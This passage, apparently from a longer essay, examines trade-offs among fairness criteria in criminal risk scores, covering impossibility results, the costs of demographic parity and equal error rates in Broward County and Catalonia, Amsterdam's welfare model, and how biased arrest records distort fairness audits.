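In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell, Bynum and colleagues studied the conflict among false positive rates, false negative rates and either accuracy or predictive value. They let each measure differ between groups by a few points and asked how many combinations remain possible. They did not study selection rates.

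For accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, the possible combinations of error rates are exactly those in which a group's false positive and false negative rates differ by at most 2*t*/*d*. Here *t* is the tolerance and *d* is the difference between the groups' base rates. With a tolerance of 5 points, every combination is possible when the base rates differ by 10 points, and three quarters are possible when they differ by 20.

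This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the count includes useless decisions, such as one that gets 90% of each kind of person wrong. The count also doesn't reflect what an actual score can achieve.

Predictive value has no such formula, so Bell and colleagues had a computer count the solutions on a grid of whole percentages. With no tolerance, solutions existed only where the base rates were equal. With a tolerance of 5 points, they found many wherever the base rates differed by less than 20 points, and more when the base rates were near 50% or the predictive value was high. Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that near-equality on all their conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The two results are consistent because a tolerance of 5 points is large enough to allow solutions outside those two cases.

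The hypothetical court can do well on this test if it detains fewer people. For example, it could detain all 125 people in group B's high band and 167 of the 375 in group A's, chosen at random.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 16.7% | 12.5% |
| False positive rate | 5.6% | 3.6% |
| False negative rate | 67% | 67% |
| Predictive value | 80% | 80% |

All four measures are within 5 percentage points of each other, which agrees with Bell and colleagues' finding that a tighter limit on the number of people selected can make the standards easier to reconcile. Yet the court releases two thirds of the reoffenders, and a high-band defendant is certain to be jailed in group B but more likely than not to be released in group A. A tolerance in percentage points is also lenient when the rates are small, so a defendant in group A who would not reoffend is still 1.56 times as likely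 to be jailed as one in group B.

Bell and colleagues also tested real data on exams, loans, diabetes and American households. For each outcome, they asked whether any set of people could be selected so that 30% of the selections were wrong and all three measures were close to equal between the groups. The table gives some of their results, with the ratio of the groups' odds added. This ratio is one group's *p*/(1 − *p*), the factor in Chouldechova's formula, divided by the other's.

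| Outcome and groups | Lowest and highest base rate | Gap in points | Ratio of odds | Share of people selected at which it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, by race | 41.7% and 50.0% | 8.3 | 1.4 | Any |
| German exam, by sex | 10.0% and 13.9% | 3.8 | 1.4 | 5–90% |
| Maths exam, town and country | 28.1% and 39.9% | 11.8 | 1.7 | 5–90% |
| Travel time, by race | 48.5% and 69.2% | 20.6 | 2.4 | 5–55% |
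| Ukrainian exam, by sex | 4.3% and 10.7% | 6.4 | 2.7 | None |
| German exam, town and country | 8.6% and 27.0% | 18.4 | 3.9 | None |

In these cases the odds ratio predicts the result better than the gap in points. A 20.6-point gap left room when the outcome was common, but a 6.4-point gap left none when it was rare.

Bell and colleagues' success is weaker than it looks because their program chose people whose outcomes it already knew. It showed that a suitable set of people exists, but not how a judge could find them in advance using only each defendant's file. In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, Hsu, Mazumder and colleagues work on the harder task of fitting a usable rule that comes as close as possible to parity, equal error rates and equal predictive values together.

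Bell and colleagues also prove that dividing people by two characteristics at once, such as race and sex, never narrows the largest gap in base rates and usually widens it. A court will therefore find it harder to come close to meeting both standards if it compares young Black men with older white women, as well as Black defendants with white defendants overall.

Bell and colleagues used no crime data. The rearrest rates in Broward County have an odds ratio of 1.6, or about 1.8 after Barenstein's correction, which is in the range where near-equality was often possible. Violent crime before trial is a harder case because it is rare. Suppose 5% of one group and 2% of another would be rearrested for a violent felony, both within Pollanen's usual range. The gap is only 3 points, but the odds ratio is 2.6, close to that of the Ukrainian exam, for which Bell and colleagues found no selection that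 worked.

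## Who bears the cost of each choice

No rule can satisfy both standards in the invented court, so whoever picks the rule also decides who is jailed by mistake and who becomes the victim of a crime that detention would have prevented. The table compares four rules, each with 500 jail places. The last column gives the number of places each rule would need to hold 400 reoffenders, the number held under the single threshold.

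| Rule | Wrongly detained, A and B | Reoffenders released, A and B | Reoffenders detained | Places needed to hold 400 reoffenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 75 and 25 | 100 and 200 | 400 | 500 |
| Equal false positive rates | 60 and 70 | 160 and 170 | 370 | 544 |
| Demographic parity | 50 and 100 | 200 and 150 | 350 | 583 |
| Equalized odds | 77 and 90 | 209 and 157 | 334 | 645 |

The single threshold produces the fewest false positives and the fewest false negatives. Each detention place the court gives to someone who would not reoffend leaves one more reoffender free. Of the 700 people who would reoffend, the court releases 300 under the single threshold. It releases 30 more (10%) under equal false positive rates, 50 more (17%) under parity and about 66 more (22%) under equalized odds.

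To avoid the extra crimes under parity, the court would have to jail more people, 583 in total. Of these, 183 would be harmless, compared with 100 harmless people detained under the single threshold. Parity can therefore harm either victims or defendants, depending on how many places the jail has.

Equalized odds does the most harm and benefits group A little. The court jails 108 fewer people from group A who would reoffend, but just as many who would not, because the rule makes it predict as badly for group A as for group B.

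### Defendants and their neighbours

Under demographic parity, a court releases 125 people from group A whom it would have jailed under the single threshold, and 100 of them would reoffend. It also jails 125 more people from group B, of whom 50 would reoffend. Whether this is good for group A depends partly on who the victims of the reoffending are.

Suppose that every crime harms someone from the offender's own group, an extreme version of the pattern in violent crime, and that a detention does half as much harm as a crime, as a 50% threshold implies. Group A then avoids 125 detentions, equal in harm to 62.5 crimes, but suffers 100 more crimes, so it is worse off by the equivalent of 37.5 crimes. Group B suffers 125 more detentions and avoids only 50 crimes, so it is worse off by the equivalent of 12.5 crimes.

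The threshold is the risk at which detaining someone does as much good as harm. Parity releases people from group A who are above it and jails people from group B who are below it. If offenders' victims belong to their own group, both groups end up worse off. Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that adjusting for unequal error rates can cause this kind of harm to members of every group.

The result changes if some crimes have victims outside the offender's group. With the same numbers, parity leaves group A neither better nor worse off when three quarters of crimes stay within the offender's group. If the share is lower, parity makes group A better off and group B worse off. Parity puts more people from group B in jail whatever the share, and if the share is below two thirds, group B also has more victims.

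The harm of detention may also differ between groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that jailing the only carer of young children probably does more harm than jailing someone without children, and that their calculation leaves out long-term effects. If jail has already taken many parents and earners from group A's neighbourhoods, one more detention there might do more than 80% as much harm as a crime. Group A would then gain from parity even if all the victims were neighbours. A defender of parity needs evidence that detention does this much harm or that many victims are outsiders.

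Even when a group gains or loses overall, its members do not share the effect equally. Parity keeps 25 harmless defendants from group A out of detention, but it also frees 100 others who go on to harm people, and those victims may never have been involved with the courts.

### The theorem on thresholds

The invented court has only three risk bands, so its figures might be a quirk of the example. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove a general result for populations in which risk varies smoothly. With no fairness requirement, the best rule is a single threshold at *c*, the harm of one detention measured in crimes prevented. The theorem gives the best rule under each of three requirements:

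| Requirement | Best rule |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | One risk threshold for each group |
| Equal false positive rates | One risk threshold for each group, at different values from those for parity |
| Conditional demographic parity | One threshold for each combination of group and legitimate factors |

Each best rule is unique, apart from changes that affect a negligible share of people. Threshold rules are also still best if the court allows a gap between groups, for example if their false positive rates may differ by up to five points.

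A companion result shows that giving each detention a fixed weight *c* against the crime it prevents is equivalent to fixing the number of detentions and preventing as much crime as possible. It is therefore reasonable to compare rules at 500 detention places each, although a court that kept *c* fixed would usually detain a different number under each rule.

When a court uses a different risk threshold for each group, it sometimes releases one defendant and jails another who is equally risky or less so. Corbett-Davies and colleagues doubt that American law would allow such a rule for racial groups.

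Demographic parity can force a court to depart from its chosen risk threshold even when two groups reoffend equally often overall. If everyone in one group has a 30% risk, while half of another group has a 10% risk and half has a 50% risk, both groups have a base rate of 30%. A court with a 40% threshold would detain nobody from the first group and half of the second. To equalise the detention rates, it would have to detain people with a 30% risk or release people with a 50% risk.

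The theorem also suggests how that loss grows. Moving one detention place from a person at group A's threshold to a person at group B's adds a loss equal to the difference between the two thresholds. When the thresholds start equal, the first few moves add almost no loss because the people swapped have nearly the same risk. Later moves add more as the thresholds separate. Closing half of a gap in detention rates would therefore usually cause much less than half of the loss from closing it completely.

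### The price in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the harm from each requirement using their model of violent reoffending among 3,377 Broward defendants. Every rule detained 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk. They fitted the model and chose the thresholds using 70% of the defendants, measured the results on the other 30%, and averaged over 100 random splits.

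| Requirement | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional parity, given prior convictions | 10% | 4% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |

Detaining 30% of the people in the file means about 1,010 detentions. Parity would therefore jail about 170 people whom the single threshold would release, and release about 170 riskier people in their place. Equal false positive rates would exchange about 140 people, and conditional parity about 100. Crime increases least per person exchanged under conditional parity and most under full parity, as expected if later exchanges add more crime, but the figures are too rounded to support a firm conclusion.

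The harm is smaller than in the invented court, where demographic parity led to the release of 17% more reoffenders and equal false positive rates to 10% more. The invented score has wide gaps between its risk bands, so every exchange means detaining someone with a 40% risk of reoffending instead of someone with an 80% risk. With a real score, the people exchanged can have closer risks.

The single threshold, however, detains 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Someone could reasonably accept 9% more violent crime to remove this 22-point gap, or think that increase far too high. The estimates do not determine which view is right, but they show that the harm is not trivial under either choice.

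There are reasons to doubt the exact percentages. The file includes everyone arrested for violence within two years, but includes other defendants only if they spent two years at liberty without such an arrest. Because the records end in April 2016, this rule seems to keep too many reoffenders, the same mistake Barenstein found in ProPublica's files. The estimates also count only arrests for violence and weight every violent crime equally. Corbett-Davies and colleagues did not estimate the cost of equalising both error rates, the rule with the highest cost in the invented court.

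### Whether the cost is overstated

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that estimates like these exaggerate how much society loses by making predictions fairer. In their COMPAS experiment, they compared standard models with models adjusted for demographic parity and for equal error rates. Their tables sort 1,244 people by the model's prediction and by whether they were rearrested.

"Positive" in those tables means low risk, although the article uses the word inconsistently. At one point it defines a "positive" as a person rated high risk, but its conclusion calls a harmless person rated high risk a false negative, which makes "positive" mean low risk. The row totals show that the tables follow the second usage. True positives and false negatives add up to 359 of the 621 Black defendants and 444 of the 623 others. If those were the people with a new arrest, the rearrest rates would be 58% for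 Black defendants and 71% for the others. If they were the people without one, the rates would be 42% and 29%, close to Barenstein's corrected figures of 43% for Black defendants and 30% for white ones.

| | Standard model | Adjusted for parity | Standard model, second test | Adjusted for equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, Black | 63 | 2 | 96 | 27 |
| Wrongly flagged, others | 27 | 1 | 45 | 12 |
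| Rearrested but not flagged, Black | 107 | 250 | 62 | 133 |
| Rearrested but not flagged, others | 124 | 171 | 89 | 128 |
| All people flagged | 300 | 23 | 431 | 219 |

The parity model flags 23 people out of 1,244, fewer than 2%. It misses 421 of the 441 people who were rearrested, while the standard model misses 231. It reaches near-equal selection rates by flagging almost nobody, so we can learn little from it about the drawbacks of a parity rule that still detains a useful number of people.

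The often-quoted 31% fall in accuracy for Black defendants seems to measure how well the models predict COMPAS ratings, not reoffending. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai explain that their main dataset does not record who reoffended. Judged by rearrest, the share of correct predictions fell from 73% to 59% for Black defendants and from 76% to 72% for others.

When critics object that demographic parity misses more reoffenders, its supporters mainly reply that rearrest is the wrong measure. If police arrest Black people more readily than others for the same conduct, some of the people counted as missed reoffenders would not appear as reoffenders in a fair record. How inaccurate arrest records are is a separate question, but excessive arrests of Black people cannot explain the parity model's misses among people who were not Black. It missed 171 of the 179 who were rearrested, up from 124 before the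 adjustment.

They make a better point that a judge deciding on release mostly worries about violence, while the COMPAS data include any new offence. Someone who is unlikely to hurt anybody may be very likely to be rearrested for possessing drugs, and releasing that person is then counted as a harm. This is a good objection to any estimate based on all arrests, but it is weaker against the Broward estimates above, which included only arrests for violent offences.

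The model adjusted for equal error rates wrongly flags 102 fewer people than the standard model but misses 110 more who were rearrested, so its overall accuracy falls only slightly, from 76.5% to 75.9%. On balance, it removes the flag from 212 people, 110 of whom (52%) were rearrested. A court would therefore approve of the change only if its threshold for flagging someone were above 52%.

But the adjusted model does not equalise the error rates, at least when judged by rearrest. It wrongly flags 7.5% of Black defendants who were not rearrested and 2.7% of other defendants who were not, and it misses 51% of the Black defendants who were rearrested and 72% of the others. Its main effect is to flag half as many people. A court can do that with a single, higher threshold, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest, so the test does not separate the harm from leniency from the harm from equalising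 error rates. A comparison that holds the number of flags fixed, as the Broward estimates do, is more informative.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also describe an earlier mortgage study by Khern-am-nuai and Leying Zou, in which the lender, rather than any group of applicants, bears the cost. An adjusted model cut the gap in approval rates between Black applicants and others from 17.4 to 1.5 percentage points by approving more applicants from both groups. Approvals rose from 4,722 to 12,494 for Black applicants and by 6% for other applicants, and the lender took on the extra risk. The study can't show how large that risk was, because its data recorded whether lenders had approved each application, not whether borrowers repaid. Its "errors" are therefore departures from past lending decisions.

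A court can also release more defendants from every group, but the people those additional defendants harm, rather than the court, bear the consequences.

### When equality comes cheaply

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* also makes an argument that applies even if the records are reliable. It draws on work by Emily Black and others on model multiplicity, the observation that there are almost always several models that predict an outcome equally well. If two models are equally accurate and one has smaller gaps between groups, a court cannot justify choosing the other by its accuracy.

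This is consistent with the theorem that the best rule is unique, because the theorem assumes that the court knows everyone's true risk. In practice, people build models from limited records, and two models can rank people differently while making the same total number of mistakes. Choosing the fairer one then adds no mistakes. Once a model uses the available information as well as possible, any further equality means more mistakes.

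In 2021 Kit Rodolfa, Hemank Lamba and Rayid Ghani studied programmes in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety that could each help only a limited number of people. They set a separate cutoff for each group so that the programmes would find a similar share of the people in need in each, and accuracy hardly fell.

That is encouraging, but it applies only partly to detention. Closing a modest gap means swapping who is selected among people near the cutoff, which reduces accuracy little, but Broward's gaps are large. A person wrongly selected for detention also goes to jail, whereas the programmes provided help, so a person selected by mistake lost at most some time and the person passed over lost the help.

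### When equally accurate models disagree about a person

Multiplicity also creates a problem for individuals. If one model rates a prisoner high risk and an equally accurate model rates him low, his rating depends on which model the prison happened to adopt. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, measured how often this happens in Catalonia, where prison staff have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. Its ratings inform decisions about parole, prison conditions and rehabilitation programmes.

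Singh and Castillo worked with researchers at the Catalan justice department to turn the legal definition of reoffending into an algorithm. The algorithm uses court and prison records to determine whether someone returned to prison for a crime committed within five years of release. They applied it to 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, then fitted models that add up whole-number points for facts about a prisoner. They constrained the models so that progress in prison, such as more education, can never raise the score.

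One study collected 78 models whose error on past cases was within one percentage point of the starting model's and whose error rates were similar across age, sex and nationality groups. The models gave quite different weights to the same facts. Even so, two models drawn at random gave the same result for 91% of the people released in 2019, and all 78 gave the same result for nearly 70%. The people for whom the results differed were mostly close to the cutoff.

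For that remaining 30%, Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest score that any of the models assigns. A prisoner is then rated high risk only if all 78 models rate him so. They base this on the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. In idw's *Im Zweifel für das geringere Risiko* (2026), a German press release about the study, Singh explains that he finds it hard to justify giving someone a higher score only because of a random choice among several equally good models.

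The table gives results for the 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% returned to prison. The second row gives the average for ten models fitted with no attempt to narrow the gaps between groups.

| | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy | Largest gap between groups, false positive and false negative rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi, as now used | 5.2% | 84.3% | 71.5% | 7.5 and 15.0 points |
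| One new model | 43.0% | 17.0% | 64.6% | 2.5 and 5.9 points |
| Lowest score of 78 models | 27.8% | 31.1% | 71.2% | 0.5 and 5.9 points |

Compared with a single new model, the lowest-score policy would wrongly flag about 200 fewer people and miss about 77 more who returned to prison. Around 27% of those who lose the flag would reoffend, about the same share as among everyone released that year. This leniency misses relatively few people who reoffend, and it needs no information about anyone's group. The gaps in error rates stay about as small or shrink.

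Part of the gain comes from skewed training data, as Singh and Castillo discuss. For people released between 2015 and 2018, the models could learn only from those who had already reoffended, because nobody could yet be sure about the rest. More than half of the training cases were therefore reoffenders, compared with 29% of the people released in 2019. As a result, the new models flag too many people, and any policy that flags fewer will look more accurate. A single model with a higher cutoff would probably have had a similar effect. Singh and Castillo's policy had better balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates among reoffenders and non-reoffenders) than averaging the models, picking one at random or taking the highest score.

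The policy is also lenient only compared with the new models. RisCanvi, as currently used, wrongly flags 5.2% of people who do not reoffend, while the lowest-score policy wrongly flags 27.8%. If Catalonia switched to this policy, about 300 more of the people released in a year like 2019 who would not reoffend would leave prison with a high-risk rating, or perhaps leave later because of it. The prisons would also identify 69% of future reoffenders instead of 16%. Singh and Castillo acknowledge that the policy is worse for public safety than a single new model, but replacing the old tool would change more for prisoners than choosing between those two options.

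Adding a model to the pool can only lower a person's lowest score or leave it the same, so a prison that collected 200 models would flag fewer people than one that collected 78. Choosing how many models to collect, and how close in accuracy they must be, is therefore much like choosing a threshold, and a prison service should make that choice just as openly.

Singh and Castillo limit their proposal to punitive decisions, where a mistaken high score harms the person who receives it. Staff also use RisCanvi to design rehabilitation programmes, where a low score can mean less support. The same policy could therefore keep a prisoner out of a stricter regime but also deny him a place on a course.

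### Women and men with the same score

Adjusting for some differences between groups makes a score more accurate. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that women are typically less likely to commit a violent crime than men with similar criminal records, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk. Wisconsin uses separate tools for women and men for this reason.

Suppose a court has 100 jail places for 100 women and 100 men who all have the same risk score, and that 55 of the women and 65 of the men would reoffend if released. If the court ignores sex and draws lots, it detains about 50 of each, and about 60 of the 100 detainees would have reoffended. If it takes sex into account, it detains only the men, 65 of whom would have reoffended. The second policy prevents more crime with the same number of places, and it detains 35 people who would not have reoffended, compared with about 40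 under the lottery.

All 35 of them are men, though, while the lottery would have wrongly jailed about 18 men and 22 women. The adjustment is fair in the sense that it applies one risk threshold to everyone, using the best estimate of each person's risk. But a harmless man among the 35 still has reason to complain that he is in jail because other men reoffend more often than women do. The harmless defendant from group A has the same kind of complaint, and a court that dismisses one but takes the other seriously should be ready to explain why.

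In most places, demographic parity between the sexes would mean jailing women at risk levels at which men are released.

A court should not assume that the difference between women and men is in the same direction everywhere. In the Catalan data, 47% of the women returned to prison after release, compared with 38% of the men. These figures cover everyone released, not women and men with the same score or record, and only 655 of the 17,542 releases were of women. But they suggest that a correction based on Wisconsin data could be wrong in Catalonia, and that each jurisdiction has to check its own records.

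### Amsterdam's adjusted model

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model for welfare applications, reported in 2025 by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, shows how an adjustment can shift the burden in a way nobody planned. The model, Smart Check, picked out applications for caseworkers to investigate for possible errors or fraud. In early tests it wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones. The city's team gave different weights to the past cases in the training data, and the gap narrowed.

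The city then tried the model on real applications. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding problem cases. The city abandoned the project.

The people Amsterdam's model wrongly flagged faced an investigation into their finances, and adjusting the model moved that burden from one group to others without reducing it. The team had tuned the model on old cases, and the new applicants differed from them. A court that used last year's defendants to set a separate threshold for each group would run the same risk. Amsterdam could discover the shift within months because caseworkers could investigate the flagged applications. A court would find it harder to notice, since it never learns what the people it jails would have done if released.

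## When arrest records misstate who reoffends

Even for the people it releases, a court rarely learns who reoffended, only who was arrested again. Some people reoffend without being caught. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) calls them "hidden recidivists". Police also arrest some people who have committed no new crime. If either happens more often in one racial group than in another, a comparison of the groups' error rates can be wrong, even about which group has the higher rate. Demographic parity is unaffected because it doesn't use outcomes.

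### A flawless rule that looks unfair

Take two new groups, C and D, with 1,000 defendants each. In both groups, 300 people would reoffend if released. Police would arrest 60% of the reoffenders in group C, 40% of those in group D, and nobody else. A rule flags exactly the 600 reoffenders. It makes no mistakes, and it satisfies demographic parity because it flags 30% of each group. An auditor with only the arrest records would see this:

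| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, arrested | 180 | 120 |
| Flagged, not arrested | 120 | 180 |
| Not flagged, not arrested | 700 | 700 |
| Recorded base rate | 18% | 12% |
| Recorded false positive rate | 14.6% | 20.5% |
| Recorded false negative rate | 0% | 0% |
| Recorded predictive value | 60% | 40% |

The rule seems biased against group D, whose reoffenders are more likely to escape arrest. To equalise the recorded false positive rates, a court would have to release about 85 reoffenders from group D or detain about 48 harmless people from group C. In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2023) warn that naively applying a fairness constraint to biased data can make the unfairness worse. They base this warning on their analysis and on experiments with credit and income data.

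These errors affect some measures more than others. If police arrest the same share of flagged and unflagged reoffenders within a group, the arrested reoffenders are a representative sample of all of them, and the recorded false negative rate is correct. The recorded predictive value is the true value multiplied by the share of the group's reoffenders who are arrested, so it can be compared between groups only if that share is the same in both.

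Missed arrests distort the false positive rate most, because people whom the court flagged and who reoffended without being caught are recorded as wrongly flagged. Suppose police caught exactly half of the reoffenders in both groups of the invented court with the single threshold. The recorded false positive rates would be 28% for group A and 9% for group B, instead of the true 12.5% and 3.6%. The gap would double even though police treated the groups alike. The predictive values would both be 40%, which is too low but still equal.

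Wrongful arrests distort the false negative rate instead. Suppose police also arrest 35 harmless people from group C and 7 from group D. The flawless rule did not flag them, but their arrests make them look like reoffenders it missed, so its recorded false negative rate is 16% in group C and 6% in group D.

Counting convictions instead of arrests would remove some wrongful arrests but miss more real offences, since some guilty people are never convicted. Singh and Castillo prefer convictions for their Catalan study because a court has examined the evidence and because arrest rates often differ between groups. They also point out that people can return to prison without committing a new crime.

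### What a model learns from arrests

Suppose a model's inputs include each person's group and enough information to identify who would reoffend. Trained on arrests, it would give reoffenders a score of 60% in group C and 40% in group D, because those are their chances of arrest. A court that detains everyone with a score above 50% would jail all 300 reoffenders from group C and nobody from group D. The score would pass a calibration test, because 60% of the people with a score of 60% get arrested.

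A model without group membership as an input would give every reoffender a score of 50%, because police arrest 300 of the 600 reoffenders. Any threshold below that correctly identifies the reoffenders in both groups. But this better model would fail the calibration test, because among people with the same score, police arrest 60% in group C and 40% in group D. An analyst who tried to fix this by adding group membership, or a proxy for it such as neighbourhood, would produce the first model.

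Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) argue in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that a model should leave out a fact if, among people who are alike on the model's other facts, it is associated with a higher risk of arrest but a lower risk of offending, or the reverse. Neighbourhood may be such a fact. Imagine two defendants with three earlier arrests each, one from an area where police catch 60% of offences and one from an area where they catch 40%. The first has probably committed about five offences and the second seven or eight. The first is more likely to be arrested again but less likely to reoffend, so adding neighbourhood to a model that predicts arrest makes their scores less accurate as estimates of reoffending. The usual advice, which Corbett-Davies and Goel also give, is that more information makes scores fairer. That holds when the recorded outcome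 is the one the court cares about, but it may fail when arrests are used to measure reoffending.

A score can also help create the arrests that seem to confirm it. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe a Chicago police list that was meant to predict who would be involved in gun violence, as offender or victim. Officers allegedly used it as an informal list of suspects. The list predicted who would be arrested, not who would be involved in gun violence.

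### Drugs and violence

The gap between arrests and offending varies greatly by offence, and the evidence of bias against Black people is strongest for drugs. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite figures showing that Black people make up 29% of drug arrests in the United States and an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users. Taken at face value, these figures imply that a Black user is about 2.9 times as likely to be arrested as a non-Black user. Arrests for selling and differences in how much or how publicly people use drugs may account for part of that ratio, but surveys suggest that white people are at least as likely as Black people to sell drugs.

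The pattern is different for violent crime. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) studied almost 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 American states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one offender and one victim, each recorded as Black or white. The table shows the share of incidents that led to an arrest.

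| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| All | 56% | 42% |

White offenders were more likely to be arrested for every offence. Most of the difference comes from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But half of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders took place in Memphis, compared with 5% of those by white offenders, which creates a 20-point gap in arrest rates across the state. Detroit has the same effect on the figures for Michigan.

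Fogliato and colleagues suggest two explanations for the low arrest rates in places with many Black offenders. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The effect of race also remained unclear in a statistical model that adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, because its direction depended on the sample. When the victim was white, white offenders were generally more likely to be arrested than Black offenders, but this difference shrank or reversed when the victim was Black.

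These percentages cover only crimes that police knew about. In 2019, about two in five violent victimisations in the United States were reported to police, so the share of all violent crimes that end in an arrest is much lower. The data may also include wrongful arrests, which the study could not identify.

A tool trained on rearrests in both Tennessee cities would underestimate how often Memphis defendants, most of whom are Black, reoffend. It would also underestimate the risk from sex offenders, because police make an arrest in only about a quarter of rapes. Because police catch some kinds of offender more often than others, both the criminal record that goes into the score and the outcome it predicts are inaccurate.

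Other studies find a bias against Black suspects more broadly. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite a meta-analysis in which police were consistently more likely to arrest Black suspects than white ones. They also report an estimate that police are more than twice as likely to arrest Black people for an offence, and refer to a study by Brendan Lantz and Marin Wenger. Fogliato and colleagues describe the same study differently. They say Black offenders were less likely to be arrested overall, and only slightly more likely when a Black and a white person had offended together. "Slightly" and "more than twice" cannot both be right. Comparing people who offended together is the better test of how officers treat individuals, because it holds the crime and the place fixed.

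Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's evidence from New York's stop-and-frisk policy is also inconclusive. Police stops had a hit rate of 2.5% for Black people and 11% for white people, from which they infer that officers stopped Black people on less evidence. The large gap makes this plausible but doesn't establish it, because hit rates average over all stops and can differ between groups even when officers require the same evidence to stop anyone.

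### What this does to risk scores

Most tests of risk scores treat arrest as an unbiased measure of crime, according to Neil and Zanger-Tishler's (2024) review, *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, which found little research on how much bias the records introduce. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) tried to measure it in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*. They took 10,000 people from the arrest records of Harris County, Texas, and calculated the scores that four tools in current use would give them. They then compared Black and white people of the same sex, similar age and similar arrests. Black people scored higher, by between 0.5% and 2.8% of each tool's range.

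Zilka and colleagues next estimated the crimes missing from the records. If police made 100 arrests for an offence in some group, and national surveys suggest that one such offence in five leads to an arrest, the group would have committed about 500 offences, 400 of them missing from the records. The arrest rates for drug offences and drink-driving came from people's reports of their own offences, and the rates for other offences came from victims' reports. The researchers assigned the missing crimes at random within each group, giving more to people with more arrests, and matched people again on their total number of crimes.

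| Tool | Gap, matched on arrests | Gap, matched on estimated crimes |
|---|---|---|
| PSA, any new arrest | 1.1% | 7.1% |
| PSA, violent arrest | 0.9% | 4.7% |
| Virginia's pretrial tool | 2.8% | 10.7% |
| OGRS3, a reconviction scale | 0.5% | 4.5% |

Black people now scored higher by 4.5% to 10.7% of the range. On the PSA's six-point scale for new arrests, the gap is about a third of a point. That is small for any one defendant, but it would move some people across a threshold. The gap in the violence score is smaller, probably because drug and drink-driving arrests affect it less.

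These estimates are rough because they apply national arrest rates to one county and assume that people who already have a record committed all the missing crimes. When Zilka and colleagues relaxed this assumption, the gaps shrank a little. They found no similar increase for Hispanic people, but their survey of victims was too small to give separate arrest rates for that group.

### COMPAS with hidden reoffenders

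Northpointe's side of the COMPAS dispute attributed the unequal error rates to unequal reoffending. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova examined what would happen to the error rates if Black and white defendants in ProPublica's file had actually reoffended equally often, and the records differed only because the police had missed some white reoffenders. This would require about 295 missed reoffenders among the 2,454 white defendants.

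We don't know how COMPAS scored the 295 hidden white reoffenders, but we can bound their effect on the error rates. The true false positive rate for white defendants would be 5% if COMPAS had flagged all of them and 29% if it had flagged none. Both are below the recorded 45% for Black defendants. The false negative rate for white defendants would be between 37% and 60%, still above the 28% for Black defendants. If COMPAS had flagged the hidden reoffenders as often as the arrested ones, the gap in false positive rates would widen from 21 points to 28.

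So anyone who rejects the arrest records as biased against Black defendants has a stronger complaint about COMPAS than ProPublica made. The calculation makes the simplifying assumption that all the reoffenders missing from the records are white, but the result depends on how many more are missing among white defendants than among Black ones.

Findings about calibration are also fragile. COMPAS passed the usual statistical test for calibration, but it would fail if as few as 20 white defendants with a score of 8 had reoffended without being recorded. That is the worst case, and a score can fail a significance test while being only slightly off, so the result is better read as a reason for caution about the test than as evidence that COMPAS is badly calibrated.

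The same method can also show that a score's apparent bias may come from errors in the arrest records. A tool that Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova built from Pennsylvania sentencing records appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders. If the police had missed just 6.9% of the white reoffenders, distributed in a particular way across the risk scores, the tool would have been calibrated.

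### Three conclusions from the same bad records

Some people conclude that a court should prefer demographic parity, or at least that its drawbacks are smaller than they seem. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that if rearrest overstates the risk of Black defendants, a constraint that narrows the gap in predictions corrects the error and need not make predictions of real reoffending less accurate. This holds for groups C and D, where parity leads the court to the rule that makes no errors, because both groups reoffend equally often. In general, the argument assumes that policing accounts for all or most of the recorded gap.

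Cofone and Khern-am-nuai know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate, and add that reliable figures on who commits crimes do not exist. In the COMPAS data, they find that Black defendants had a rearrest rate 12 to 19 points higher than that of otherwise similar white defendants, and they treat this gap as bias. But a real difference in reoffending would produce the same gap, and no one can tell from arrest data alone how much of it is bias. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also support their case by comparing arrests for violence with the smaller number of convictions for it, but the arrest figures are from 2015 and the conviction figures from 2006.

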